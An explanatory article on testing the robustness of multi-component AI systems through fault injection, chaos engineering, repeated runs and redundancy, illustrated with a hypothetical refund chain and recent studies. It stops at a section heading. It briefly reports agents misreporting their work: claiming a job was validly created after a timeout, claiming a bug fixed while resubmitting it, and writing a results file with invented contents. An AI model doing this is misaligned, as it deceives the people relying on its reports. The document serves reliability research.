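# Stress Tests and Parallel Runs for Judging the Robustness of Multi-Component AI Systems

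## Multi-component AI systems and the two methods of testing them

A multi-component AI system combines one or more models with the tools they can call, a memory, checkers that inspect results, and the code that connects these parts. The models are mostly large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to continue a given text. An assistant that searches a company's records, drafts a reply and runs the draft through a filter is such a system, even if only one of its parts is a model.

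Researchers often call a multi-component AI system a "compound AI system". Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *The shift from models to compound AI systems* and claimed that the best results in AI increasingly come from systems with multiple components. The survey *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) also applies the term to multi-agent systems, language model pipelines and language model programs. These labels overlap so much that the choice between them matters little. The terms *harness* and *agent* matter more. A harness is the code around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text it works from) and passes its outputs on. An agent is a model with a harness that lets it observe something, act, and continue from the result.

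A *single-model evaluation* tests one model, usually in a standard harness with nothing failing around it, and produces one score. That score omits much of what determines whether a deployed system works. In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026), for instance, a guardrail (a filter before or after the model) enforces safety rules independently of the model that does the task, so the model's safety score does not describe the whole system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, also warn that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe together, since one agent's mistake can become the next agent's starting point.

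Two methods test the system as a whole. A stress test deliberately disturbs it. Parallel operation runs the system more than once, or runs several versions of it, on the same work and compares the results.

### How control and information pass between the parts

Control determines which part runs next, and information is what that part has to work with. Both are often drawn as a graph. In *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025), each node is a module, and each arrow means that one module's output becomes another's input. These graphs contain no loops, which suits a fixed procedure. An agent that calls a tool, reads the reply and then chooses whether to call again needs a loop, and the number of repetitions isn't known in advance.

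Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, borrow three basic layouts from management science:

- In a *chain*, messages go one way. Every agent except the two at the ends has exactly one agent before it and one after it, and everything an agent knows about earlier work comes through its predecessor.
- In a *hierarchy*, one agent sits at the top and every other agent has exactly one superior. The top agent typically splits the task, hands out the pieces and assembles the results. As Reid and colleagues point out, the subordinates generally do not see the full task, so a bad split at the top affects all of them.
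- In a *flat group*, every agent can exchange messages with every other and none is in charge. Five agents then have 20 one-way connections, against 4 in a chain or a hierarchy of the same size.

Researchers use these labels more loosely than the definitions suggest. Huang and colleagues themselves sketch one hierarchy as an agent above two that talk to each other, which is not a tree. The "flat" workflow in *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a chain of planner, worker, verifier and decision agent, with an extra link that carries the worker's evidence straight to the decision agent. The two groups rank flat and hierarchical systems in opposite order for resilience, probably partly because they use the same labels for different wiring.

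### The refund system

A hypothetical online shop automates its refunds with a chain of three parts. A *lookup agent* finds the customer's order in the database and passes on a record of the item, price and delivery date. A *decision agent* applies the shop's refund rules to that record and approves or refuses the refund. A *checker* inspects the decision and either releases it or stops it and sends the case to an employee.

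Zhou and colleagues distinguish four points at which messages pass through such a workflow, and the refund system has all of them. The customer's request reaches the lookup agent (task dispatch), the agent queries the database (action request), the database returns a record (observation), and the agent forwards the record to the decision agent (evidence handoff). Because agents often write these messages in ordinary language, a message can lose half its content and still be readable, whereas the same loss in a stricter data format would have produced an error.

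Suppose the lookup agent is right in 95% of cases, the decision agent is right in 90%, and the checker catches 80% of wrong decisions. If the errors are independent, the chance that a decision is correct before checking is

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, or 85.5%,

and the share of all requests that end in an undetected error is

(1 − 0.855) × (1 − 0.80) = 0.145 × 0.20 = 0.029, or 2.9%.

Out of 1,000 requests, 855 decisions are right and 145 are wrong. The checker stops 116 of the wrong ones, and the other 29 go out to customers. The lookup agent causes 50 of the 145 errors, and the decision agent causes the other 95 despite having the right record.

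This calculation makes several assumptions. It assumes that the decision agent's 90% holds for the orders that the lookup agent got right, but some orders, such as those with split deliveries or partial returns, probably cause errors in both agents. It also assumes that every wrong record leads to a wrong decision, although a delivery date that is off by two days often leads to the same decision. Perhaps the least plausible assumption is that the checker's 80% applies equally to both sources of error. A checker that reads the same wrong record as the decision agent has nothing to compare it with, so dependent errors could push the true figure well above 2.9%. The calculation also leaves out false alarms, so the shop cannot use it to estimate how many correct decisions employees will have to review. Finally, it assumes that the three percentages, measured earlier, still hold when the database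 is slow, a message arrives incomplete or customers ask about a new product.

### Fault, failure, reliability, robustness and oracle

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out definitions that much of the field still uses. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is a part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge to be the cause. Many errors never affect the service. In the refund system, a database that returns an outdated record is a fault, and the resulting wrong delivery date in the decision agent's context is an error. A failure occurs if the shop then pays a refund to which the customer had no right, but not if the customer had a right to it anyway.

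Whether an event counts as a fault or a failure depends on where one draws the system boundary, since Avizienis and colleagues treat every component as a system in its own right. If a lookup agent returns the wrong order, the agent has failed, but the refund system has a fault in one part. From here on, a fault is a defect or disturbance in one part, and a failure is a wrong result or harmful action of the whole system. A *silent failure* is one that no part signals when it happens, as with the 29 wrong decisions above.

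Avizienis and colleagues define *reliability* as the continuity of correct service. For a system that handles separate requests, this means how dependably it gets them right under normal conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the term more broadly, dividing it into consistency, robustness, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (whether damage is limited when something goes wrong). The narrower sense is more useful for distinguishing the two test methods.

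*Robustness* is how well a system maintains its performance when conditions get worse. Rabanser and colleagues measure it as accuracy with faults divided by accuracy without them, capped at 1. If slow database replies reduced the refund system's accuracy from 85.5% to 60%, its robustness to that fault would be about 0.70. The ratio needs to be reported with the original accuracy, because a poor system whose accuracy falls from 40% to 39% still scores 0.975.

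All of these measurements require an *oracle*, which is whatever decides whether a result is correct. For refunds, it could be a reference program that applies the shop's rules to the true order data, or an experienced employee who reviews the case. The checker cannot serve as the oracle because it is part of the system and misses one wrong decision in five. The choice of oracle partly determines what counts as a failure. In one run that Zhou and colleagues describe, the final answer matched the expected one word for word, so an oracle that checked only the answer would have passed it. Their oracle also required supporting evidence, and the run failed because three pieces of that evidence had been lost along the way.

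### What each method can answer

A *stress test* puts a system under conditions chosen to make it fail. A stress test is a *fault injection* when the tester inserts a particular fault at a particular point in the running system. Parallel operation comes in three forms, and testers use each to learn something different.

| Method | What the tester does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Stress test | Creates bad conditions, such as a database that returns outdated records | What happens when this goes wrong, and does any part signal it? |
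| Repeated runs | Runs one unchanged system several times, independently, on the same task | How much does the result depend on chance? |
| Different versions | Gives the same task to systems that differ in model, instructions or design | Where do they disagree, and do they make the same mistakes? |
| Shadow operation | Feeds a new system the live inputs of the one in use, while its outputs have no effect | How would the new system do on real work? |

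Most conventional software gives the same output for the same input, so repeating a run would be nearly pointless. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an agent can approve a refund at nine o'clock and refuse an identical request at ten. Two measures of this reliability are *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k succeed. A shop that wants every customer with the same case to get the correct answer needs *pass^k*.

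The methods also differ in how much they need an oracle. Comparing runs reveals disagreements without one, which is a large practical advantage when nobody has worked out the right answers beforehand. However, it does not show which run is right, and runs can agree because the system makes the same mistake every time. A stress test needs an oracle from the start, and it also needs undisturbed runs for comparison. Even with no injected fault, the refund system gets 14.5% of its decisions wrong before checking. Without the undisturbed runs, the tester would blame the fault for errors that would have happened anyway.

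A stress test by itself also cannot show how often the shop will lose money. It shows the effect of an outdated record, but finding out how often outdated records turn up requires observing the system in use.

### Where the methods come from

Zhou and colleagues trace fault injection from its beginnings in hardware, where early techniques imitated faults in processors and memory, to later tools that made input and output operations fail in distributed software, or that dropped, delayed and corrupted network traffic. Testers have always injected faults because many are too rare or too dangerous to wait for.

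Netflix applied the idea to its live system with ChaosMonkey, a program that randomly shuts down the company's own servers. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) describes the procedure as an experiment with a hypothesis. Engineers first choose a measure of normal operation, in Netflix's case the number of video streams that start per second. They predict that losing one server will leave it unchanged, shut the server down, and compare. If the number moves outside its normal range, the prediction was wrong and the recovery code needs repair. This practice is called *chaos engineering*. According to Zhang and colleagues, it differs from older fault injection mainly because it takes place in the live system. A live system has its true size and real users, which no test environment quite reproduces, but the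 experiment can do real damage, and the tester can use only the oracles available in production. Video starts per second are a good oracle, but a refund system has nothing comparable, because the number of refunds per hour can look normal while the wrong people receive them.

Researchers have only recently begun applying chaos engineering to language-model agents. Owotogbe (2025), in *Assessing and Enhancing the Robustness of LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Through Chaos Engineering*, called this application largely unexplored and proposed a research plan. The October 2026 study by Zhou and colleagues covers more than 29,000 runs.

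Engineers began running different versions of a program in parallel because identical copies do not protect against bugs. De Florio (2016), in *Application-level Fault-Tolerance Protocols*, explains this through the work of Brian Randell, who argued in 1975 that programs need redundancy of design. Hardware components fail at random, so a second identical component usually still works when the first breaks, but two copies of a program contain the same bug and fail on the same input. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis responded with *N-version programming*, in which separate teams write programs from one specification and the system runs them side by side and compares their outputs. They hoped that separate teams would make separate mistakes, but a later experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson did not support this. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several versions fail at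 once for one shared reason. This is an obvious worry for AI systems, since agents from different suppliers may well run on the same model.

### Running a system with redundancy, and measuring one with it

Chen and Avizienis wanted redundancy to keep a system working. The same extra runs can also show how good a system is, and the two uses are easy to confuse. Avizienis and colleagues distinguish fault tolerance, which helps a system deliver a trustworthy service by preventing failures when faults are present, from fault removal and fault forecasting, which give people grounds to trust that service.

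Suppose the shop uses three decision agents on each request, each right in 90% of cases, with independent errors and only two possible answers. If the majority decides, the result is right in 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2% of cases, given a correct record. This use of redundancy improves the service the customer gets. If the shop instead keeps one agent in charge and only records what the other two would have done, the customer still gets the right result in 90% of cases, but the shop learns that the agents disagree in 27% of cases and which cases to check. It cannot detect the 0.1% of cases in which all three agree on the wrong answer this way, and that share grows if the agents have weaknesses in common.

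A shop can do both, as long as it logs the individual votes before combining them. A system that stores only the majority's answer discards the evidence that one of its agents has started to go wrong, and the problem may go unnoticed for months until a second agent does the same. The vote also adds a part that can break, so the 97.2% is a prediction about a new system, which needs its own stress test.

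## Injecting faults into a working system

A fault injection needs an undisturbed run for comparison. The two runs should differ only in the fault, and most of the effort goes into ensuring this.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) documents each step of such an experiment unusually well. Its 24 tasks come from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a public test of how well models use tools. Each task runs in a simulated environment, such as a travel booking service or a file system, that stores the effects of the agent's actions. Six models attempted the tasks with and without faults, in 1,920 trials.

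### Choosing the fault and where it enters

The tester first describes normal operation in terms a program can check. For the refund system, the description could require that after each case the shop's records contain exactly one refund or one refusal, and that it follows the shop's rules. A check that only looks for a refund would miss the double payments that some faults cause. The description should also include the number of steps per case, since an agent can still complete a case after a fault by taking more steps. In Kraishan's trials, a timeout added about half a step on average, and a renamed parameter added nearly two.

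The tester then picks the boundary where the fault enters. This can be a call to a model, a call to a tool, or a message between two agents, which is where Zhou and colleagues injected theirs. A small piece of code sits at the boundary and passes everything through unchanged except at the chosen moment, so the tester doesn't have to rewrite the agent or the tool.

Testers commonly set how often the fault occurs in one of two ways. Kraishan inserted one fault per trial, at the first suitable call after the task's halfway point (measured in user requests), which makes it fairly clear what caused any difference. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) instead gave every tool call a fixed chance of failing, 17.5% in the main experiment's setting. This is closer to real operation, but longer tasks are more likely to include a fault. A task with two tool calls has a 1 − 0.825² = 32% chance of at least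 one fault, and a task with five calls has a 1 − 0.825⁵ = 62% chance. If agents do worse on long tasks under this scheme, part of the reason is that they encountered more faults. And because the tester chose the 17.5%, the resulting failure rate is not an estimate of the failure rate in operation.

### The clean run, and whether the fault arrived

The clean run uses the same model, task, instructions and starting state, without the fault. A single clean run is an unreliable reference when the model chooses its words partly at random. Kraishan counted a trial as recovered if it left the environment in exactly the same state as a clean run by the same model on the same task. Two clean runs ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate was 59.6% after a timeout, 59.2% after a renamed parameter and 60.4% after a wrong value. Almost all of the shortfall from 100% therefore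 occurs without any fault, and a tester who expected 100% would wrongly blame these faults for it. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the rate, to 39.9%.

Other researchers reduce the variation itself. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record every tool reply during the clean run and play the same replies back in the faulted run, with one changed. If the agent then makes a call that the clean run never made, the call goes to the real tool. They can also add a third run with the same fault and a repair, such as an automatic retry, to see whether the repair works. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, go further and run their models in software that always produces the same words for the same input. Any difference between two runs must then come from what the researchers changed. However, deployed agents often choose partly at random, and Woo and colleagues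 acknowledge that they did not measure how well their results apply to such agents.

A fault can also fail to arrive, because the agent may never call the tool that the tester broke. Kraishan's missing-tool fault took effect in only 71% of its trials, compared with 99% for timeouts. Kraishan dropped every trial in which the fault never fired, which left 1,694. Suppose one kept them, and the untouched trials did as well as clean ones. The apparent recovery rate for a missing tool would then be

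0.71 × 39.9% + 0.29 × 63.3% ≈ 46.7%,

and the fault would look milder than it is. Dropping trials isn't free either, since the remaining ones are those in which the agent chose to use the broken tool, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, applied a stricter rule and recorded trials as unknown when the logs could not confirm what the fault had done. This covered 500 trials on each of two platforms, where the fault was supposed to drop or delay a tool's reply. Xu also ran a separate supplement in which the injector left a record.

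### Scoring the end state and computing retained success

The score should depend on what the agent did, not on what it reported. In one of Mazumder and Lia's runs, a tool that validates the timing of scheduled jobs timed out, but the agent still reported that the job was valid and had been created. Gupta avoids relying on such reports by checking the final database. If the task is to book the cheapest flight from London to Paris for Bob, the run passes when the database shows a confirmed reservation in his name on the $300 flight rather than the $500 one, regardless of the steps the agent took.

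Checking only the end state can miss errors, though. The wrong values Kraishan injected left end states nearly unchanged, partly because agents often read a value and passed it on to the user without writing it anywhere. A refund system that gives customers the wrong delivery date would pass the same kind of check, so the tester also needs to check what the system reports.

*Retained success* is success under faults divided by success without them, essentially the robustness ratio of Rabanser and colleagues without the cap at 1. For Kraishan's missing tool it is 39.9 / 63.3 = 0.63, and for timeouts it is 0.94. Suppose the shop compares two versions of its refund system on 100 clean and 100 faulted cases each:

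| | Success without faults | Success under faults | Retained success | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 90% | 72% | 0.80 | 0.70 to 0.92 |
| Version B | 50% | 45% | 0.90 | 0.67 to 1.21 |

Version B has the better ratio, but it gets 27 fewer cases in 100 right under faults. Its ratio may be high only because it solves just the simple cases, which need few tool calls and so have few points where a fault can occur. The low baseline also makes the ratio less certain. The interval for Version B is more than twice as wide, and the data are compatible with the fault doing no damage.

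A tester with matched runs can report both success rates and also count how many cases changed in each direction. With 100 cases, a fall of five points could mean that five cases went from right to wrong, or that 20 did while 15 others went from wrong to right. In the second situation, most of the changes come from random variation, not the fault.

### Which faults a retry can cure

Retrying is the repair that takes the least effort. It works if the cause goes away by itself and the agent receives a signal that it has a reason to retry.

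| Fault | What reaches the agent | Can a retry cure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | An error after a waiting limit | Usually, but the action may already have taken place |
| Rate limit (the service refuses because of too many requests) | An error | Yes, after a pause, unless the provider has suspended the account |
| Partial reply | A reply with a piece missing, often without an error | Yes, if the cut was accidental and the agent notices it |
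| Changed data format | An error, or a familiar field under a new name | No, the agent has to change its call or its reading of the reply |
| Stale data | A normal-looking reply with old values | No, as long as the source stays out of date |
| Crash | No reply | Only if the restarted system can find out what it had already done |
| Plausible but wrong content | A normal-looking reply | Rarely, since nothing prompts a second attempt and the source may repeat the mistake |

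Mazumder and Lia tested automatic retries on an agent running Llama 3.3 70B, with ten scenarios per fault. Retrying raised the number of passes from 3 to 10 for timeouts and from 5 to 10 for server errors. Passes fell from 4 to 3 for stale data and from 3 to 2 for replies that answered the wrong question, but a change of one in ten scenarios is too small to show that retrying had an effect.

Their retry also raised passes for permission errors from 3 to 10, even though retrying cannot supply a missing permission. The injected fault probably altered only one reply, so the second attempt met a working tool. In a real shop, the permission would still be missing. How long a fault lasts is therefore part of its definition, and a test in which every fault disappears after one call will overstate the robustness of any system that retries.

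Fault names need similar care, because two studies use "schema drift" for different faults. In Kraishan's study, the tool rejected the call with an explicit error when the data format changed. Mazumder and Lia renamed or removed a field in the reply. An agent has to do quite different things to detect each fault.

Whether agents notice a fault depends more on how visible it is than on its type. Kraishan's agents treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem, and the rates for timeouts, missing tools and renamed parameters were within a percentage point of each other. When the tool returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing, the rate fell to 58.8%. Even that rate overstates detection, because the agents also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases in which the call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. These percentages are approximate,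 since a language model coded the reactions and agreed with a human coder in about 86% of cases. For one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check every tool result, and detection did not measurably improve.

Models that reason at length before acting did not do better either. They noticed faults 9.3 points less often than simpler models from the same families, and changed their next action 10.4 points more often. They recovered about equally often. Three pairs of models are too few to support a general rule about reasoning models, but the result is a reason not to choose one on the assumption that it will be more careful.

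Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness with different tasks. Their five agents passed between 77 and 105 of 120 scenarios, and each did worst when a tool returned faulty data without an error. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the tool returned the 2011 census figure. The tool's reply included the year, but three of the five agents still presented the figure as current.

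### ReliabilityBench

Gupta's benchmark combines faults with two other disturbances. Its main measure is the *reliability surface* R(k, ε, λ), the average pass^k over a set of tasks, where k is the number of runs that must all succeed, ε is how strongly the tester rewords the task, and λ is how often tools fail. Light rewording swaps in synonyms, changes date formats or reorders the conditions. Medium rewording adds irrelevant details, paraphrases and mid-task corrections. The reworded task should lead to the same final database, so the same check still works.

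Gupta measured only six points on this surface, combining three levels of rewording with two fault levels, and used two runs per setting. Two models and two agent designs on 20 tasks gave 960 runs, and a separate experiment on individual faults added 320, for a total of 1,280 "episodes".

With Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell from 96.9% with the original wording (155 of 160 runs) to 88.1% with medium rewording (141 of 160). Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly 3 to 14 points for the drop. The true uncertainty is larger because the 160 runs reuse the same 20 tasks, but some loss from rewording seems fairly well supported. Gupta also gives 96.88% as the value of pass² at the corner of the surface with no faults and no rewording. The corner contains only 40 pairs of runs, and no whole number out of 40 comes to 96.88%, so that value can't be right. It does fit the 160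 runs across both fault levels.

The ranking of the two agent designs has much weaker support. *ReAct* alternates between reasoning and tool calls. *Reflexion* adds a step in which the agent writes down what went wrong and tries to learn from it. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and Reflexion from 35 of 52 (67.3%), and Gupta concludes that the simpler design copes better with stress. The gap is 13.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −3.5 to +30.5. If the two designs recovered equally well, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight. Reliably detecting a true difference of this size would take around 160 faults per design, about three times as many as Gupta had.

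The other comparisons between the designs provide no stronger evidence. With Gemini, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs with the original wording and Reflexion in 77. With medium rewording, the counts were 72 and 69. These data don't establish that ReAct, the simpler design, is more robust, though it may well be, since every additional step can go wrong.

The experiment on individual faults used only 80 runs per fault type. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits. Gupta calls rate limits the most damaging fault, but a gap as large as the one between timeouts and rate limits would arise by chance about one time in five. A mixture of faults gave 77 successes. Gupta suggests that variety may help agents adapt, but a difference of two runs is weak evidence for that.

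The paper is dated January 2025 but appeared in January 2026, when newer generations had already overtaken both Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, so its numbers should not guide anyone's choice of agent today. The framework doesn't depend on these models, though, and someone could rerun it cheaply, since all 1,280 runs cost Gupta about 10 dollars.

### The same error, delivered differently

Whether an agent retries also depends on where in the conversation the error appears. Woo and colleagues sorted errors by the right response to them. The agent should repeat the call after a dropped connection, correct the value and call again after an error that names a bad value, and stop and tell the user after a refusal of permission. They then varied how the agent learned of the error, and in some comparisons they kept the guidance identical.

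The first experiment ran each model through 720 conversations built from 60 invented scenarios. When an error appeared inside the tool's reply, where agent software normally leaves it, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. When the researchers deleted the failed call and described the error in a note attached to the user's message, the same five models almost always responded correctly.

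As a side effect, deleting the failed call kept Llama-3.1-8B from stopping after errors it could not fix. It stopped in 0 of 60 cases even when "Do not call any tool again." was added to the note. When the note came in a new user message after the failed call, the model stopped in 59 of 60.

A second experiment with 13 models compared deleting the failed call with keeping it and adding a new message. Keeping it was better by 3.9 points among the smaller models and 5.3 points among the larger ones. Without the two Llama models that had the stopping problem, though, the difference was practically zero in both groups, so the averages make a very large effect in one model family look like a modest general benefit. Llama-3.3-70B stopped correctly in 95% of cases with the usual delivery, in 2% with the failed call deleted, and in 100% with it kept and a new message added.

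Finally, Woo and colleagues built the better delivery into the software that runs the models, which then had to detect errors by itself. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for the smaller models and 10.5 for the larger. The change had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. The gain may have been limited partly because the software gave correct guidance for only 29.8% of ToolMaze's explicit errors and none for most of the others. An alternative that was given the exact type of every injected fault scored 17 to 19 points higher still, despite using a weaker form of delivery. ToolMaze counts a run as passed if the agent stops after a permanent fault, so some successful runs don't finish the task.

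In a small test, a coding agent was blocked from accessing a data service. With the new delivery, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without it, the agent reported the problem in only 7, and in 5 it wrote a results file whose contents it must have invented.

A tester who injects a fault by writing an error message into the conversation is testing the message and its position as well as the agent. Breaking the tool itself is safer, because the system's own harness then delivers the error as it would in operation. The result applies to that model in that harness and may not hold for the same model in another.

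### Retrying an action that may already have happened

A call can take effect even if its reply is lost. If the refund system orders a payment and the confirmation gets lost, a retry may pay the customer twice. Woo and colleagues warn about this risk themselves, because they instruct agents to repeat a call without knowing whether repeating it is safe.

The standard protection is to make the action *idempotent*, meaning that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The shop can attach an identifier to each refund, and the payment service ignores a second request with the same identifier. Xu tested whether this protection is enough.

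Xu first collected 96 model responses that proposed tool actions, such as adding an alert or changing a support ticket. During the trials, the harness replayed these responses instead of running a model, so any difference between trials came from the code around the model. In 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux, Xu injected ten classes of fault, including crashes at various moments, lost replies, duplicate requests and failed log writes. Xu used a record kept at the target system, separate from the harness's own log, to determine what had actually happened.

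The full version of the harness recorded each action before sending it, gave it a fixed identifier, and, after a crash, queried the target to check whether the action had taken place, a step Xu calls *reconciliation*. In 200 trials with crashes or duplicate requests, the full version never repeated an action, while each of three simpler versions did so in 117. Switching off reconciliation caused no repeats, but in all 100 trials where the harness crashed just after the action, it could not determine whether the action had happened. In the refund system, the customer would be refunded exactly once, but the case would stay open because the system would have no confirmation of the refund.

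This result is partly due to how Xu built the harness, which reports an unfinished action as uncertain when it receives the same request again. A harness that resent the request with the same identifier might have received a confirmation and closed the case, if the target confirms repeated requests. So reconciliation may not be the only solution, but some way of finding out the outcome is necessary.

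The overall share of 117 in 200 depends on the mix of actions Xu chose, so it isn't a probability either. In the later trials with lost or delayed replies, the simpler versions repeated every added alert and every ticket update, but never a change that the target accepts only from a particular starting state.

These safeguards slowed the full harness to about one-seventh the speed of the simplest one (3 operations per second compared with 21 on Windows, and 42 compared with 319 on Linux). The full harness also kept a case open until the evidence was complete, so when Xu made the evidence log fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved.

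The study has not been peer-reviewed, its data are not public, and its thousands of trials reuse only 24 constructed cases on a target that Xu controlled. Results such as 0 in 100 versus 100 in 100 mainly confirm that each mechanism works when the fault it is meant to handle occurs.

### Following a fault with llmmas-otel

Comparing end states shows whether a fault did harm. To see how it did harm, the tester needs a *trace*, a timed record of every step in a run. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that produces traces and injects faults at the same boundaries. It uses OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does.

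A developer marks the boundaries in an existing system, runs a task once without faults, and runs it again with a rule such as "delay the message from the planner to the coder by one second". The affected step can then appear at the same place in both traces. In the faulted trace, the step has a label showing the type of fault and the rule that triggered it, so the developer can confirm that the fault arrived.

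The tool can delay, drop or shorten messages between agents. It can make tools time out, disappear or return malformed output, and it can cause similar faults in model calls, including rate limits and network errors. Its list of tool faults does not include stale data or plausible wrong values, which the agents in Kraishan's study and in Mazumder and Lia's study handled worst.

Seyedghorban and colleagues injected one-second delays in tests on 30 programming tasks, with five runs per task and condition. They measured *amplification*, the extra running time divided by the injected delay. In a demonstration with two agents, amplification averaged 1.05 when they delayed a model call and 1.30 when they delayed a message. In ChatDev, a system in which several agents design, write and test software together, the averages were 48.1 and 59.2, so a one-second delay apparently added most of a minute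 to the running time.

They read this as a small disturbance cascading through many later steps, but there is reason to doubt that interpretation. A delay changes no text, so unless it triggers a time limit, nothing should make the agents work differently afterwards. ChatDev's running time probably varies a lot even without a delay, since its agents can talk for more or fewer rounds, and dividing that variation by one second produces large numbers. The medians, 13.9 and 6.6, are far below the averages, which suggests that a few very long runs account for much of the effect. The published table gives no amplification for the fault-free runs. Computing it between pairs of those runs would settle the matter, just as Kraishan's 63.3% showed how much of the apparent damage was already there.

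The tool cannot yet compare two traces automatically, summarise them, rank the likely causes of a failure or write a debugging report, so users have to read the traces themselves. Automating the comparison will be hard for systems that behave partly at random, because once two runs have diverged, later differences may have nothing to do with the fault. Seyedghorban and colleagues are also working on injecting faults into an agent's memory and into the coordination between agents, which the current version cannot do.

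## How an error spreads from one component to the others

A fault in one part causes a failure only if other parts use the damaged result and none of them corrects it. Zhou and colleagues divide this process into four stages. Suppose the connection breaks while the lookup agent is sending an order record to the decision agent. The broken connection is the *source*. The *symptom* is what the receiver gets, here a record missing its last line, which stated that the shop had already refunded half the price. The decision agent then approves a full refund, and the checker, which reads the same record, releases it. These changes in the system's behaviour are the *consequence*. The *outcome* is that the customer gets back one and a half times the price.

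The error can stop at any stage. The network software may resend the message, the decision agent may query the database again, or the shop's rules may forbid a refund for some other reason.

A tester can know the source of an error and still not know which symptom to expect. Zhou and colleagues disturbed the network in 3,600 runs and recorded what reached the receiving agent. In 36.0% of the runs, they found none of the symptoms they were tracking. A fixed delay led to a late message in 58.3% of runs and a timeout in 41.7%. Lost data and interrupted connections also caused timeouts. When the researchers corrupted individual data packets, no agent accepted corrupted content, probably because network protocols check packets and discard damaged ones. To test how agents handle damaged content, a tester therefore has to alter the message itself.

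### Why a damaged message can look valid

Unlike a form, a message in ordinary language has no required fields that a program can check. "Headphones, 80 euros, delivered on 3 May" looks like a complete record even if a sentence about an earlier refund is missing. The decision agent would notice the omission only if it knew what a complete record contains and checked for it.

Zhou and colleagues had complete detection records for 8,335 failed runs. In 1,722 of them (20.7%), the system carried on without any immediate sign of trouble. The share varied greatly with the type of fault:

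| Fault | Share of failures that were silent |
|---|---|
| Part of the content missing | 76.2% |
| Content altered | 26.3% |
| Old message delivered again | 10.0% |
| Request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost on its way to the next agent | 0% |
| Message too late for its deadline | 0% |

Missing content accounts for 69.6% of the silent failures, so the overall 20.7% depends heavily on how often the researchers chose to inject that fault.

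A verifier may not stop an error from spreading. In the run with the right answer but incomplete evidence, the verifier accepted the message, which its rules required it to reject.

Huang and colleagues found something similar in programs written by groups of agents. In one exchange, an agent claimed in a comment that it had fixed a bug but resubmitted the same faulty line of code, and the other agent approved it. Errors of meaning, such as a loop that starts at the wrong number, generally did more damage than errors of syntax. When the researchers raised the share of faulty lines in a message from 40% to 60%, three of six systems did better, apparently because the errors became obvious enough that other agents asked for a correction.

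### The communication-fault study

Zhou and colleagues' main experiment used 100 tasks from five domains: online shopping, shop administration, a discussion forum, repairs to real software projects, and office work in a simulated company. They ran each task three times in every combination of three layouts, three model configurations, and seven conditions, one clean and six faulty. This produced 18,900 of the study's more than 29,000 runs. Of the 16,200 planned faults, 15,882 reached their target.

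Of these applied faults, 89.4% had a recorded consequence downstream and 80.2% ended in failure. In total, 1,457 runs succeeded despite a recorded consequence.

The 80.2% failure rate averages layouts with very different results. The flat layout succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, the chain in 3.3% and the hierarchy in 3.2%, so testing only chains would have given a failure rate of about 97%. The 80.2% also includes tasks that fail without any fault. Counting only cases where the matching clean run succeeded gives a better idea of the damage. The faults then led to failure in 96.5 to 97.2% of runs in the chain and the hierarchy, and in 36.8 to 61.6% in the flat layout, depending on the model.

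The failure rates also depend on the definition of success. In the flat layout, all software repairs failed when content was missing, but only 3.1% failed when it was altered. This difference probably reflects the oracle's requirement for supporting evidence, which an incomplete message could not meet, rather than greater damage to the repairs themselves. In the shopping tasks, altered content led to failure more often (99.6%) than missing content (53.0%). There the agent could complete its action in the shop before the fault occurred, and the run could still fail because of the evidence presented afterwards. A company that cares only about whether the action was correct would count some of these runs differently.

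The damage from the same fault also varied widely depending on when it occurred. In administration tasks where the clean run had succeeded, the chain with DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of the three models, still succeeded in 90.7% of runs after losing a request and in 72.2% after losing an observation, meaning a reply from a tool. It never succeeded when the evidence was lost on its way to the verifier.

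An agent can look again for lost information while it is still working with its tools. Zhou and colleagues examined traces of 110 runs with a lost observation, from the chain and the hierarchy. In 82 of them, a later observation supplied a table of data again, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 runs all failed. The worker stopped using its tools once it had handed over its evidence, and none of the 110 matching runs made another tool call. In the forum, software and office tasks, agents did not look again even after an early loss, and no run in the comparison succeeded after a request or observation was lost.

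### A second path to the evidence

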